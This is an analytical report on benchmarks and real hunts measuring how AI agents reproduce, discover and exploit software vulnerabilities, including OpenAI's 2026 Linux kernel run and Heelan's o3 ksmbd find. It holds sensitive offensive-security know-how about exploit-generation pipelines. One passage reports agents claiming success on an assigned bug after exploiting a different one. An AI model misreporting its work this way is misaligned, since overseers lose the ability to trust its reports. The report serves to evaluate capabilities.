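With only 15 flaws, the ratio is very uncertain. A second success without a description would have halved it to 6.5. The researchers judged success by hand, and the 87% depends on repeated attempts. A single attempt with the description succeeded only 40% of the time. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, which limits what it could have memorized, but the agent could see web search results and may have found further information about them online.

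Several of the same researchers then tried to get a better result without giving the agents descriptions of the flaws. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) divided the work among a team of GPT-4 agents. A planning agent explored a website and decided what to attack, and a manager then chose among specialists in particular kinds of web flaw. The specialists had documents about those kinds of flaw. The researchers tested the team on 14 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, and made sure that the agents did not look them up with a search engine. Because the flaws were already public, this was a test of rediscovery, despite the paper's title.

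In five attempts per flaw, the team exploited 42% of the flaws, twice as many as a single GPT-4 agent also without descriptions. A single agent with descriptions did about 1.8 times as well as the team, which implies an *R* of about 3.6 for the single agent. Using a team therefore reduced the gap from about 3.6 to about 1.8. Fang and colleagues found a much higher *R* of 13 for a single agent of the same kind on a different set of flaws.

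Much of the improvement came from planning. When Zhu and colleagues used the specialists at random, without the planner and manager, the system exploited only a sixth as many flaws in five attempts. A description narrows where an agent looks and what kind of flaw it looks for, and the planner partly replaced the description by working through the possibilities systematically. *R* therefore depends on the agent software as well as the model.

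One of the team's runs also shows how a scoring rule can miss a real finding. The target was a cross-site scripting flaw in a program for managing websites. Such a flaw lets an attacker plant code that runs in other visitors' browsers. On one attempt, the specialist exploited a cross-site scripting flaw in the page for writing posts, but the publicly reported flaw was in a different part of the program. The specialist reached the reported flaw on the next attempt. If it had stopped one attempt earlier, a test that counted only the reported flaw would have recorded a failure.

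### Tests of models from 2026

On some tests, more recent models still do much better when they are given information about the vulnerability. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gave agents 110 web vulnerabilities without hints. The best system, GPT-5.5 in Codex, exploited 31 of them (28%) in at least one of three attempts. Hints about which address in the web application contained the flaw raised success by up to 21.81 percentage points. If GPT-5.5 gained this much, its *R* would be about 1.8. A weaker system with the same gain would have a higher *R*.

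*ProtoArena* (2026) varied the information given to five models as they tried to exploit flaws in how separate pieces of software communicate. At the most helpful level, the instructions explained how the flaw worked, described the layout of the system, and gave guidance for each step. The middle level removed the step-by-step guidance. At the least helpful level, the agent knew what effect to cause but had to explore the system from outside.

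Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate at all three levels, with 48.8%, 35.0% and 12.5% from most to least helpful, a ratio of 3.9 between the first and last. Qwen3.8-Max had the lowest rate at the most helpful level, 26.3%, and 8.8% at the least helpful, a ratio of 3.0. The stronger model was therefore no less dependent on information. Kimi K3 came second at the most helpful level, with 37.5%, but tied for last at the least helpful. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was more than 20 percentage points at the most helpful level and less than four at the least helpful. A developer who saw only the scores from the most helpful level would expect a much larger gap at the least helpful level than the test found.

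The most recent test based on CyberGym's vulnerabilities had very different results. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 of these vulnerabilities into tasks without source code. The agents received no description, but they did get compiled copies of the vulnerable and patched programs, with function names and sanitizers removed. GPT-5.6 in Codex triggered the target flaw in 88 tasks, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code in 85, and Kimi K3 in Kimi Code in 64.

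For 20 of the tasks, Wijayadi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 without the patched program. It triggered 11 of the flaws, compared with 18 when it had both programs, which gives an *R* of 1.6. In one task, the agent compared the programs, saw that the fix recalculated a memory address after a buffer had grown, and then exploited the flaw. With only the vulnerable program, it kept exploring inputs broadly and never reached the right part of the code.

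GPT-5.6 succeeded 11 times out of 20 without a description, patch or source code, while GPT-4.1 succeeded on only 3.5% of the tasks at Level 0, where it had the source code. But the model was not the only difference between these tests. Wijayadi and colleagues chose their mix of flaws deliberately and allowed about 1,000 model calls per task. Their runs without the patch cost $36.59 each on average, compared with roughly $2 per task in Wang and colleagues' main experiments. GPT-5.6 may also have seen some of the flaws in training, although the researchers noticed no apparent memorisation in the runs they inspected, and removing names from the compiled programs makes recall harder.

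The ratio of 1.6 is also uncertain because results vary between runs. When Wijayadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 three times on each of 20 tasks, its average success rate per run was 68.3%. That is well below the 90% it scored with both programs in the comparison, so some of the apparent benefit of the patch may be luck.

They also tested whether a description helped when the agent already had both programs. On 50 tasks, GPT-5.6 triggered 45 of the flaws without a description and 43 with one. Kimi K3 triggered 32 without and 35 with. Both differences are small enough to be chance. In Pu and colleagues' kernel tests, by contrast, the stronger model did much worse without the maintainers' explanations, even though it still had the patch. GPT-5.6 may be better than that model at working out a flaw from a patch, or the kernel flaws may have been harder to understand from the code alone.

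A description can still save time when it doesn't change the overall score. In one task, the description led Kimi K3 to an old decompression routine, and the model built a working exploit in about 2.6 hours for $9.39. Without the description, the model spent 10.7 hours and $56.30 on other parts of the program and failed.

### Whether the gap narrows as models improve

The ratios do not fall steadily from older models to newer ones.

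| Study | Model or system | Information added | With | Without | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Public description | 87% | 7% | 13 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Single GPT-4 agent | Public description | about 76% | about 21% | 3.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Description | 9.4% | 3.5% | 2.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight agents combined | Full report and checking script | 46.9% | 4.1% | 11.5 |
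| *ProtoArena* | Claude Opus 4.8 | Explanation and step-by-step guidance | 48.8% | 12.5% | 3.9 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Patched program | 90% | 55% | 1.6 |

The lowest ratio comes from the newest model, but the studies differ too much to establish a trend. The choice of comparison alone changes the ratio, which for GPT-4.1 on CyberGym was 2.7 against the description and 4.9 against the patch. Web flaws also require a different kind of search from memory errors.

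The gap can also appear to narrow because success rates cannot exceed 100%, which limits *R* to 1 divided by the success rate without information. At GPT-5.6's 55%, *R* cannot exceed 1.8, even if information let the agent solve every remaining task. The difference in percentage points can still grow. It was about 6 points for GPT-4.1 when Wang and colleagues added the description, and 35 points for GPT-5.6 when Wijayadi and colleagues added the patched program. Even when *R* is low, there can therefore be many flaws that the agent triggers only with help.

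The most useful comparison would be between CyberGym Level 0 and Level 1 scores for several generations of models, with the same agent software and budget. Nobody appears to have published Level 0 scores for current models. Their Level 1 scores have risen a great deal. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 64.9% in Codex and 86.8% in NVIDIA's own agent software. If the ratio of Level 1 to Level 0 scores were still 2.7, the higher score would imply a Level 0 score of about 32%. If the Level 0 score had stayed at 3.5%, the ratio would be about 25. GPT-5.6's results without source code make such a low score seem unlikely, but they don't show how much the gap has narrowed for an agent that has the code and lacks only the description.

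## The stages of open-ended hunting and where reproduction fits

A hunter who starts with only source code has to decide where to look and what might be wrong there, and later show that the flaw is real and new. In a CyberGym task, the testers have done nearly all of this before the agent begins. Dividing a hunt into stages makes it possible to say which part of the work a reproduction score measures, and how many more flaws an agent could find if it got better at that part.

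### From source code to a confirmed flaw

A hunt begins with choosing code worth auditing, or reading closely for security flaws. The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines, and a flaw in a part that everyone runs matters far more than one in a driver for rare hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, many of the flaws AI tools found in the kernel in 2026 were low priority, often in obscure drivers. Maintainers removed one decades-old filesystem driver after the person responsible for it said it now served largely as fodder for automated bug checkers.

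The hunter next forms a hypothesis about a flaw, for example that a function copies data into a buffer without checking the data's length. Then the hunter tries to trigger the flaw with an input or a small program. The hunter has to reject hypotheses that turn out to be false, and merge those that describe the same flaw in different words or different symptoms of one mistake.

A flaw that remains may still not count as a discovery. Someone else may have already reported it, or it may not cross a security boundary, such as the one between an ordinary user and an administrator. For example, a flaw that lets only an administrator crash the machine gives them little, since they can switch it off anyway.

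Linux maintainers receive reports from people who skip these last stages. The kernel's private security list is only for urgent, easily exploited bugs that threaten many users and give attackers abilities they should not have on a correctly configured system. Most reports sent to it describe ordinary bugs because their senders do not know which attacks the kernel's developers treat as security problems, according to Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026).

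Duplicates have been just as much of a burden. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* describes how researchers ran the same AI tools on the same code and separately reported the same bugs. Reports to the list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day over the two years to March 2026. Most were sound, but maintainers spent their time directing people to fixes merged weeks before. The kernel's revised rules warn that bugs found with AI tend to reach several researchers at once, "often on the same day". An agent can do every earlier stage well and still discover nothing new because another researcher's agent found the bug first.

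Companies build hunting systems around much the same stages. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent, since renamed Codex Security, that first writes down what a project needs to protect. It then scans the code for flaws, tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the program, and proposes a patch for a person to review.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a system, built by the security company Trail of Bits, that starts from published vulnerabilities and searches other projects for similar mistakes. Each candidate goes through two checks for false positives and further checks for duplicates before an engineer tries to confirm it. The past vulnerabilities help with the first two stages of hunting, because they suggest where to look and what to look for. OpenAI says advanced models produce many false positives, and Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every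 finding by hand before sending it to a maintainer.

By 2026, models were doing more of these stages than they had in early experiments. When Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, tried language models in 2024, the models could find real problems on small benchmark tasks but needed a lot of structure and guidance. *A flood of useful security reports* (Alden, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Linux kernel and other important projects with far less support.

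### A hypothesis that is always true

CyberGym's main task tests the triggering stage. The agent still has to navigate the code, but it starts from someone else's hypothesis, which the testers know is correct. In open-ended hunting, the hunter has to form its own hypothesis, which may be false.

Suppose an agent notices that a module unpacks compressed data without checking the unpacked length. In CyberGym's dnie task, that observation is correct and some input will overflow the buffer. In another program, an earlier function might reject every file that unpacks to more than the buffer can hold. The module would look just as suspicious, but no input could cause an overflow. An agent that had not read the earlier function could spend its whole budget looking for one that does.

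Let *p* be the share of an agent's hypotheses that are true, and *t* the share of the true ones that it can trigger. Then

share of hypotheses reproduced = *p* × *t*.

In a reproduction test, the suspected flaw is known to be real, so *p* is 1 and the score measures *t*, the share of real flaws the agent can trigger, for the flaws and descriptions that the testers chose. In a hunt, *p* depends on how well the agent reads code. If only one in ten of its suspicions is right and it can trigger 80% of those, it will trigger eight of every 100 flaws it suspects.

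Skill at triggering does help with rejecting false hypotheses, because it makes a failed attempt more informative. After an agent fails to trigger a suspected flaw, the probability that the flaw is real is

*p*(1 − *t*) ÷ (1 − *pt*).

Suppose half of an agent's hypotheses are true. If it can trigger only 10% of the true ones, a failed attempt lowers the probability that the flaw is real from 50% to 47%, so the agent has learned almost nothing. If it can trigger 80%, a failed attempt lowers the probability to 17%, and moving on is sensible. In a reproduction test, *p* is 1, so the probability stays at 1 however often the agent fails.

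The kernel's reporting rules rely on similar reasoning. A report must include a PoC, and if an AI tool cannot produce one that works, the rules advise maintainers to seriously question whether the report is valid. This advice becomes more reliable as the tools get better at triggering real flaws.

An agent's *t* in a hunt may also differ from its reproduction score. In a hunt, the agent tries to trigger flaws it understood well enough to notice, which may be easier than triggering flaws a tester picked. But it can also be right that a function is faulty and wrong about the cause. Pu and colleagues' agent failed on several kernel flaws because of this kind of misunderstanding, even when it had the maintainers' patch.

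*ExploitGym* starts later still, from an input that already triggers the flaw, so it too leaves out choosing the code and forming the hypothesis.

### OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel

A hunt OpenAI ran in mid-October 2026 shows how many findings can survive each stage. The company published the results on 4 November and produced the counts itself. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI had not released at the time of the hunt.

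The aim was to find privilege escalation flaws, which let an ordinary user gain root access, or full control of a machine. A first group of agents looked for security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach. They selected 5,034 targets containing about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*.

A second group of agents read this code and identified 2,308 candidate flaws within 12 hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*. Other agents tried to trigger each candidate in an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 (74.7%) in 30 hours.

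Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* further divides the reproduced findings by their effect. Of these, 1,238 could lead to root access and 313 could leak information from kernel memory, which attackers often use to get past the kernel's defences. If no finding belonged to both groups, the other 173 had a real effect on the kernel but led to neither root access nor a leak.

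Exploit-writing agents then worked on machines with standard Linux protections switched on. They produced 1,169 working root exploits and 291 demonstrations of leaks. OpenAI grouped the root exploits by the flaw they relied on and found 948 distinct flaws. Since duplicates remained even at this final stage, the 1,724 reproduced findings probably contain many too. If duplicates were equally common there, those findings would represent about 1,400 flaws.

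The run cost $1,213,430 in OpenAI API credits, or about $1,280 for each distinct root flaw. Both figures include the leaks, the failed candidates and the patches that the agents wrote, but not the wages of the people who designed the system and reviewed its results.

Press accounts differ on the 584 candidates that the agents failed to reproduce. Punto Informatico calls them false positives. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that incorrect analysis by the model accounted for 3% of "the remaining findings". It is unclear whether this means 3% of the 584, which would be about 18 candidates, or 3% of a larger group, such as all 2,308 candidates, which would be about 69.

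The difference affects what the 74.7% measures. If Punto Informatico is right, the agents triggered every real flaw they suspected, so *t* was 100% and *p* was 74.7%. If the 3% figure is right, *p* was between 97% and 99%, and *t* was between 75% and 77%. The second account seems more plausible, since it would be surprising if agents triggered every real flaw in such a large list. Some may need unusual hardware or timing that a virtual machine does not easily provide. A test on known vulnerabilities would help settle this, because *p* would be 100% and any failure would be a failure to trigger a real flaw.

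### How many findings people confirmed

The 948 flaws had passed OpenAI's automated checks, which had been unreliable before. In an earlier run, human reviewers found that 20 of 200 claimed root exploits used a different flaw from the one assigned to the agent. OpenAI then tightened the instructions and added an independent check.

OpenAI's security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending a report to the kernel's maintainers. Help Net Security says the company had sent hundreds of reports and patches when it published its results, so the researchers had checked at least those. TechRadar goes further and says they reviewed all of the exploits and patches.

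When the scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, 61 of the 948 root flaws had patches in the main version of the kernel, and another 43 had patches waiting in staging. These 104 flaws, or 11% of the total, have the strongest outside evidence of being real, because a maintainer who prepares a fix has usually accepted that something was wrong. OpenAI may not have found all of them first, since some of the patches may have responded to reports from other researchers, whose contributions OpenAI acknowledged.

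Another 299 flaws had been publicly reported or discussed by the end of the ten days. Subtracting these and the 61 patched flaws from 948 leaves 588, the number that CNA reported as previously unknown. The 43 flaws with patches in staging must therefore be among the 588 or the 299. If they were a separate group that other people had reported, the number of new flaws would fall to 545.

The status of a flaw can also change during a hunt. OpenAI's agents finished triggering the candidates in 30 hours, but the counts of patched and discussed flaws reflect their status up to ten days later. A flaw could have been a zero-day when an agent found it and become public before a person finished checking it. The figure of 588 may therefore undercount the flaws that were new when the agents found them, but it is a more useful measure than 948 of what the run added to other people's work.

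OpenAI also tried the system on an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF, which uses a hardened kernel with less code for an attacker to reach. It produced 21 root exploits and 25 leaks in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,570 per root exploit. For comparison, Google had accepted 26 root exploits for zero-days from all participants during 2026. OpenAI estimated that its 21 would earn about $1.5 million if the programme accepted them, so they also still lacked outside confirmation.

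### Discovery yield as a product of stages

Discovery yield can be written as the number of targets multiplied by the rate at each stage:

*y* = targets × candidates per target × share reproduced × share that could give root access × share exploited × share distinct × share new.

The October run has a budget of $1,213,430, targets the selected 7% of the kernel, and counts only flaws that allow root access.

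| Stage | Findings left | Rate at this stage | Gain if the rate were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets chosen | 5,034 | | |
| Candidates proposed | 2,308 | 0.46 per target | no fixed limit |
| Reproduced | 1,724 | 74.7% | 1.34 times |
| Could give root access | 1,238 | 71.8% | 1.39 times |
| Exploited | 1,169 | 94.4% | 1.06 times |
| Distinct | 948 | 81.1% | 1.23 times |
| Previously unknown | 588 | 62.0% | 1.61 times |

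Multiplying the rates by 5,034 gives 588, apart from rounding. This is the yield if one accepts OpenAI's own checks as confirmation.

Reproduction tests mainly measure the ability behind the third row. If the agents had triggered every candidate, reproduced findings would have risen from 1,724 to 2,308, a factor of 1.34. With the other rates fixed, distinct root flaws would have risen from 948 to about 1,270, and new ones from 588 to about 790. These figures assume that every candidate was real. If 3% of the 584 candidates the agents failed to trigger were false positives, the factor would drop to 1.33. If 3% of all candidates were false positives, it would drop to 1.30. If all 584 were false positives, perfect triggering would have added nothing.

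The possible gain is small because the agents already reproduced 74.7% of their candidates. If they had reproduced only 9.4%, which was GPT-4.1's score on CyberGym with a description, they would have reproduced about 217 findings and ended up with about 74 new root flaws. Raising the rate from 9.4% to 74.7% multiplies the yield by about eight, while raising it from 74.7% to 100% multiplies it by at most 1.34. The 9.4% comes from different software and is only an illustration, but any low starting rate would show the same pattern. A rising reproduction score can therefore matter greatly to discovery while agents are poor at triggering flaws, but much less once they trigger most of the flaws they suspect.

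The number of candidates has no such limit. Agents could propose more by examining more code, or by finding flaws they missed in code they had already read. As in any hunt, nobody can say what share of the flaws in the 5,034 targets the agents found. A reproduction benchmark cannot measure this share either, because every task starts from a known flaw.

Examining more code would probably bring diminishing returns. The agents left out 93% of the kernel because they judged it out of reach for ordinary users or unimportant for security. Unless they chose poorly, doubling the number of targets would yield fewer than twice as many root flaws. A second look at the same code might be more productive, but it could also produce weaker hypotheses and lower the share that agents can reproduce.

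Three of the other rates depend on which flaws the agents go after, because better analysis cannot make an old flaw new or give a harmless bug a route to root access. To raise these rates, an agent has to choose code that other hunters have neglected and look for flaws with serious consequences. These early choices affect several later stages, and a benchmark that supplies the target does not test them.

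Reproduction is more important in OpenAI's account than one would infer from the factor of 1.34. OpenAI said the main operational challenge "was not discovery" but working out which findings its agents could reproduce, which boundaries those findings crossed, and which needed attention first. There were thousands of candidates, too many to examine by hand.

Both views can be right, because the formula counts flaws but not the time reviewers spend checking them. Suppose reviewers have time for 500 findings. If nobody has tried to trigger the candidates, the reviewers must try to trigger 500 unproven suspicions themselves. If agents have already triggered 1,724, the reviewers can spend all their time on findings with working evidence. Automated triggering may therefore greatly increase the number of flaws people can confirm and report, even when perfecting it would add only a third to the number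 of reproduced findings.

The formula also treats the rates as independent, although one ability can affect several of them. An agent that is better at triggering flaws may learn from its attempts and form better hypotheses. It may also take on harder candidates, and then its share of reproduced findings could fall while its yield rises. The factor of 1.34 is therefore a limit only for the October list of candidates, and a better model would produce a different list.

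### Comparing the runs of June, July and October

OpenAI reported results from two earlier hunts in the kernel, with different models.

| Run in 2026 | Model | Root exploits | API cost | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 24 | not stated | not stated |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | about $3,090 |
| October | GPT-6 Cyber | 948 | $1,213,430 | about $1,280 |

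From July to October, the number of root exploits rose 5.7 times while the cost rose 2.4 times, so the yield per dollar rose about 2.4 times. At July's cost per exploit, October's budget would have produced about 390 exploits, well short of the actual 948. July's system would probably have found even fewer with that budget, because a longer search of the same code tends to use up the easier flaws first.

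Better triggering alone is unlikely to explain this. October's agents reproduced 74.7% of their candidates. If triggering accounted for the whole 5.7-fold rise, July's agents would have reproduced only 13% of theirs, and if it accounted for the rise in yield per dollar, about 31%. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have done much worse than its predecessors. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had reproduced 39 of 100 kernel flaws from a patch without its explanatory message, and GPT-5.5 had solved 58% of the tasks in Lee and colleagues' benchmark of browser and kernel flaws.

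It might have done worse in a hunt if many of its hypotheses were false. The share reproduced would then have been low because of *p*, and the later improvement would have come from forming better hypotheses. Reproduction tests would not have shown that improvement, because the hypotheses they supply are always true.

Better exploitation probably explains part of the rise. OpenAI's ExploitGym scores were 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, which is 1.6 times as high. If success at the exploit stage of the kernel hunt rose by the same factor, the other stages would still have to raise yield by a factor of about 3.6, or yield per dollar by a factor of 1.5. This split is only rough, because the benchmark has its own mix of flaws and defences.

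Skill at finding flaws and skill at exploiting them can improve at different times. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could discover vulnerabilities but almost never exploit them. In a test on Firefox, it produced two exploits, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 181. If only working exploits counted as discoveries, the later model would have seemed far better at discovery, even if both models had noticed the same flaws.

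The June run suggests that the later stages once limited OpenAI's system in this way. GPT-5.5-Cyber identified hundreds of possible issues, but the system automatically produced only 24 root exploits and eight leaks. If "hundreds" means at least 200, no more than 16% of the issues became root exploits or leaks. In October, the agents produced 1,460 root exploits and leaks from 2,308 candidates, or 63%. Much of the progress since June may have come from getting better at triggering and exploiting flaws. Much of that improvement could have happened by July, but the final counts alone don't establish when it happened.

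Changes other than the model could also have affected the comparison between July and October. OpenAI kept developing the pipeline, and better instructions or a better division of work among agents can raise the same model's yield. The larger budget may have let agents examine parts of the kernel that July's run never reached. Costs in API credits also depend on each model's price, so a cheaper model can raise the yield per dollar without being better at the work.

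The code changed as well. According to Tom's Hardware, each Linux release fixed about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities through much of the 6.x series, and Linux 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. Many easy flaws may have been fixed before October, leaving a harder mix for the October run, in which case the comparison would understate how much the system improved. But programmers also add new flaws, and the October agents may have chosen neglected code where more easy ones remained.

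The two totals may be counts of different things. October's 948 is the number of distinct flaws after OpenAI merged duplicates among 1,169 exploits. If July's 166 is the number of exploits before merging, and duplicates were equally common then, those exploits would represent about 135 distinct flaws, and the true increase would be about sevenfold.

A rise in yield this large is good evidence that more than triggering improved, but the totals don't show which stage improved or whether the model was responsible. To find out, OpenAI could run GPT-5.6 Sol in the October pipeline on the same version of the kernel with the same budget, and compare the number of findings left after each stage.

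## New vulnerabilities found while working from known ones

An agent trying to reproduce a known vulnerability sometimes triggers a different one that nobody has reported. This may mean that reproducing and discovering vulnerabilities require the same skill, or only that an agent that tries enough inputs on faulty code will eventually trigger another flaw.

### CyberGym inputs that crashed patched programs

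Wang and colleagues went back to the CyberGym inputs that had failed because they also crashed the patched program. They ran these 759 inputs, which covered 60 projects, on the latest version of each program, and 35 still caused a crash. After tracing the causes by hand and merging duplicates, they identified nine distinct zero-days.

The nine flaws had been present for an average of at least 969 days, counting from the earliest version confirmed to contain each one. OSS-Fuzz tests these projects continuously, so its fuzzers probably had more than two years to find the flaws.

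Some of the 759 inputs had reached the intended flaw after all, by a route the patch left open. To find these, Wang and colleagues compared the error reports from the agents' inputs with those from OSS-Fuzz's saved inputs, then inspected the close matches by hand. They found 18 incomplete patches in 15 projects.

One of the 18 flaws with incomplete patches was in GDAL, a library that converts map data between formats. GDAL uses another library to read JPEG images but did not supply all the error-handling functions that library needs, so a corrupted image could crash it. The maintainers fixed this in three changes, but the benchmark treated the first as the patch, and the agents' input still crashed the program at the same place. The maintainers had finished the repair long before any agent tested it. Only one of the 18 flaws still affects the latest version of its project, so there was nothing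 left for maintainers to fix in the other 17 cases.

The paper's introduction gives slightly different counts, ten zero-days and 17 incomplete patches, but the total is still 27. The incomplete patch that still affects the latest version could fit either category, which may explain the difference. The abstract's total of 34 zero-days matches the count of nine plus the 25 found in a deliberate search of 431 projects.

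### A second bug in a Linux file server

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025), security researcher Sean Heelan describes how his test on a known flaw led to a new one. He had found the known flaw by hand while reading the code of ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. It was a use-after-free, in which a program frees a block of memory but later uses it anyway. The code that logs a user in could free that user's record while other code could still read it.

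He used this flaw to test whether o3, an OpenAI model, could rediscover it. He gave the model source code and a short explanation of how the server works, and told it to look for use-after-free flaws, the type he had found, but did not describe the flaw itself. The model had no tools and could not run the code, so it produced written reports instead of PoCs.

The first excerpt had about 3,300 lines, covering the login command and the code that handles connections. In 100 runs, o3 reported the known flaw eight times, produced 28 false positives, and found no bug 66 times. Heelan does not explain why these figures add up to 102, but some runs may have produced more than one report. Of the 36 reports that claimed a flaw, 78% were wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in three of 100 runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none.

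Heelan then gave the code for all of the server's commands, about 12,000 lines, to o3, which found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. In another run, it reported a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, in the code that logs a user out. Two connections can share one session, and one of them could log out and free the user's record while the other was still using it. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as *CVE-2025-37899*, and its entry links to three changes in the kernel's code.

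Heelan puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50 "in this case". Two correct reports in 100 runs would give the same ratio, so his "noise" may include runs that reported nothing. He does not give a separate count of false positives for the larger excerpt.

On that excerpt, o3 found the known flaw once and the unknown flaw once. One success in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to about 5%, so one flaw may have been harder to find than the other. But the model had no description of either, and only Heelan could tell which was new. Under these conditions, the model's task is the same whether it is being tested on a known flaw or searching for a new one. This is not true of a CyberGym task that includes a description.

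Heelan also learned from the new report that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate. He had suggested clearing the program's reference to the user record just after freeing it. The logout code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the record between the two steps. When he reread o3's reports on the first flaw, he found that some contained the same mistake and others identified the problem. He doubts he would have read them all carefully enough to notice, given how many reports were false.

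### Big Sleep and the search for variants

Before Heelan found a flaw similar to a known one by chance, Google's Big Sleep project had already set out to find such flaws deliberately. By the start of November 2024, its system, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found an unreported flaw in the database software SQLite, according to Willison (2024). The flaw allowed SQLite to access memory before the start of a buffer, and the developers fixed it before the faulty code was released.

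Big Sleep used variant analysis, which means searching for flaws similar to one that maintainers have already patched. Attackers kept exploiting variants of patched flaws, and the team thought fuzzing was failing to catch them. The team also considered open-ended search too ambiguous for the models of the time. Starting from an earlier fix, a model could test the specific hypothesis that programmers had made a similar mistake elsewhere.

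The hypothesis that a similar mistake exists elsewhere can be false, unlike the description in a CyberGym task, but it is a better guess than suspecting a function at random. Variant analysis helps the agent choose where to look and what to look for, but the agent must still determine whether a similar mistake is there.

The team was cautious about the result, saying that a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective (quoted in Hasnain, *From Naptime to Big Sleep*).

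Big Sleep has since worked from other kinds of clue. In July 2025, Google said it had combined the system with information from its threat-intelligence staff to find another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about. The search still had a starting point, but it was evidence of a planned attack instead of an old patch.

Newer models can search for vulnerabilities with less guidance, but developers still use variant analysis. According to OpenAI, Trail of Bits, which built the system that searches projects for variants of published vulnerabilities, found models "especially effective" at this work. TechRadar reports that in its kernel project, OpenAI also instructed the model that writes patches to look for variants so that each patch would be complete. This could catch gaps like the one Heelan noticed in his own fix.

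Reproducing a known bug can also improve the tools used to find new ones. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes a workflow whose first practical test was to replicate a known bug in the OpenBSD operating system. The writer had to steer the model by hand and used the experience to improve its instructions and note-keeping. The experience also led to a series of harnesses, from one that tests a single function to one that runs a whole virtual machine. The workflow then ran its next investigations without manual steering. Because these improvements were to the tools around the model, they would not appear in the model's own reproduction score.

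### Exploits that used a different flaw

According to Help Net Security, the 20 mismatched root exploits from the early run of OpenAI's kernel pipeline each used a zero-day other than the assigned bug. They made up 20 of 200 claimed exploits, a much higher proportion than in CyberGym, but this is a share of successes, and the account does not give the number of attempts needed to calculate a comparable rate. The 20 exploits also may not represent 20 new discoveries, because several could have used the same flaw and other agents in the pipeline may already have listed some of those flaws as candidates.

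The goal of gaining root access may also have encouraged the agents to switch bugs. A CyberGym agent stops when the program crashes, whatever the cause, but an agent told to gain root access has a reason to abandon a difficult bug when it notices an easier one. If that happened, the agents recognised a useful flaw and acted on it, which is closer to discovery than causing an unexpected crash. But they would also have reported success with the assigned bug after using a different one, and OpenAI had to add an independent check to catch this.

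*ExploitGym* builds a similar check into its scoring. An agent proves it controls a program by retrieving a secret value. A second agent reads the record of the run and rejects the exploit if it relied on a different vulnerability or copied a public exploit. This limits the score to exploits of the intended flaw, although a rejected exploit could be the most valuable result of a run.

In another evaluation, *AgentCyberRange*, agents sometimes reported valid web vulnerabilities that were missing from the benchmark's list. Some were already public, but GPT-5.5 also found a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image-generation workflows. The flaw let attackers write files to locations they should not have access to. The agents had no hints about particular flaws and had to search for them, so finding one outside the list is less surprising than it would be in a reproduction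 task.

OpenAI found a flaw in Firefox during its safety evaluations of GPT-5.5. Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate exploits for prizes, and five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew. The withdrawals suggest professional researchers had been relying on the same flaw. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the evaluation started from a known bug, so this may have been an ordinary search for new ones.

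### The rate of accidental finds

Wang and colleagues do not state how many runs produced their 759 inputs, but their set-up suggests roughly 27,000. They tested eleven models, then tried GPT-4.1 with three more agent programs and at three more levels of information. If each of these 17 tests covered all 1,507 tasks, that makes about 25,600 runs. Tests of extended reasoning with four models on 300 tasks add 1,200.

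| Source | What was found | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Zero-days | 9 | about 27,000 runs | 1 in 3,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Incomplete patches | 18 | about 27,000 runs | 1 in 1,500 |
| Wang and colleagues | Zero-days | 9 | 759 inputs that crashed patched programs | 1 in 84 |
| Heelan | New flaw | 1 | 100 runs on the larger excerpt | 1 in 100 |
| Help Net Security | Exploits using another zero-day | 20 | 200 claimed exploits | 1 in 10 |

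Only CyberGym's figure of one zero-day per 3,000 runs is based on many reproduction attempts. Wang and colleagues spent at least $40,000 on model use, or at least $4,400 for each of the nine accidental zero-days, not counting the computing time for models they ran themselves. But they wanted to run these tests anyway, so finding the zero-days took little extra work beyond having people analyse 35 inputs.

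Some of these nine may not have been found by accident. About 1,500 of the runs were at Level 0, where the agent gets no description of the flaw. The paper doesn't separate what those runs found from the rest, so the rate for agents trying to reproduce a described flaw could be lower than 1 in 3,000.

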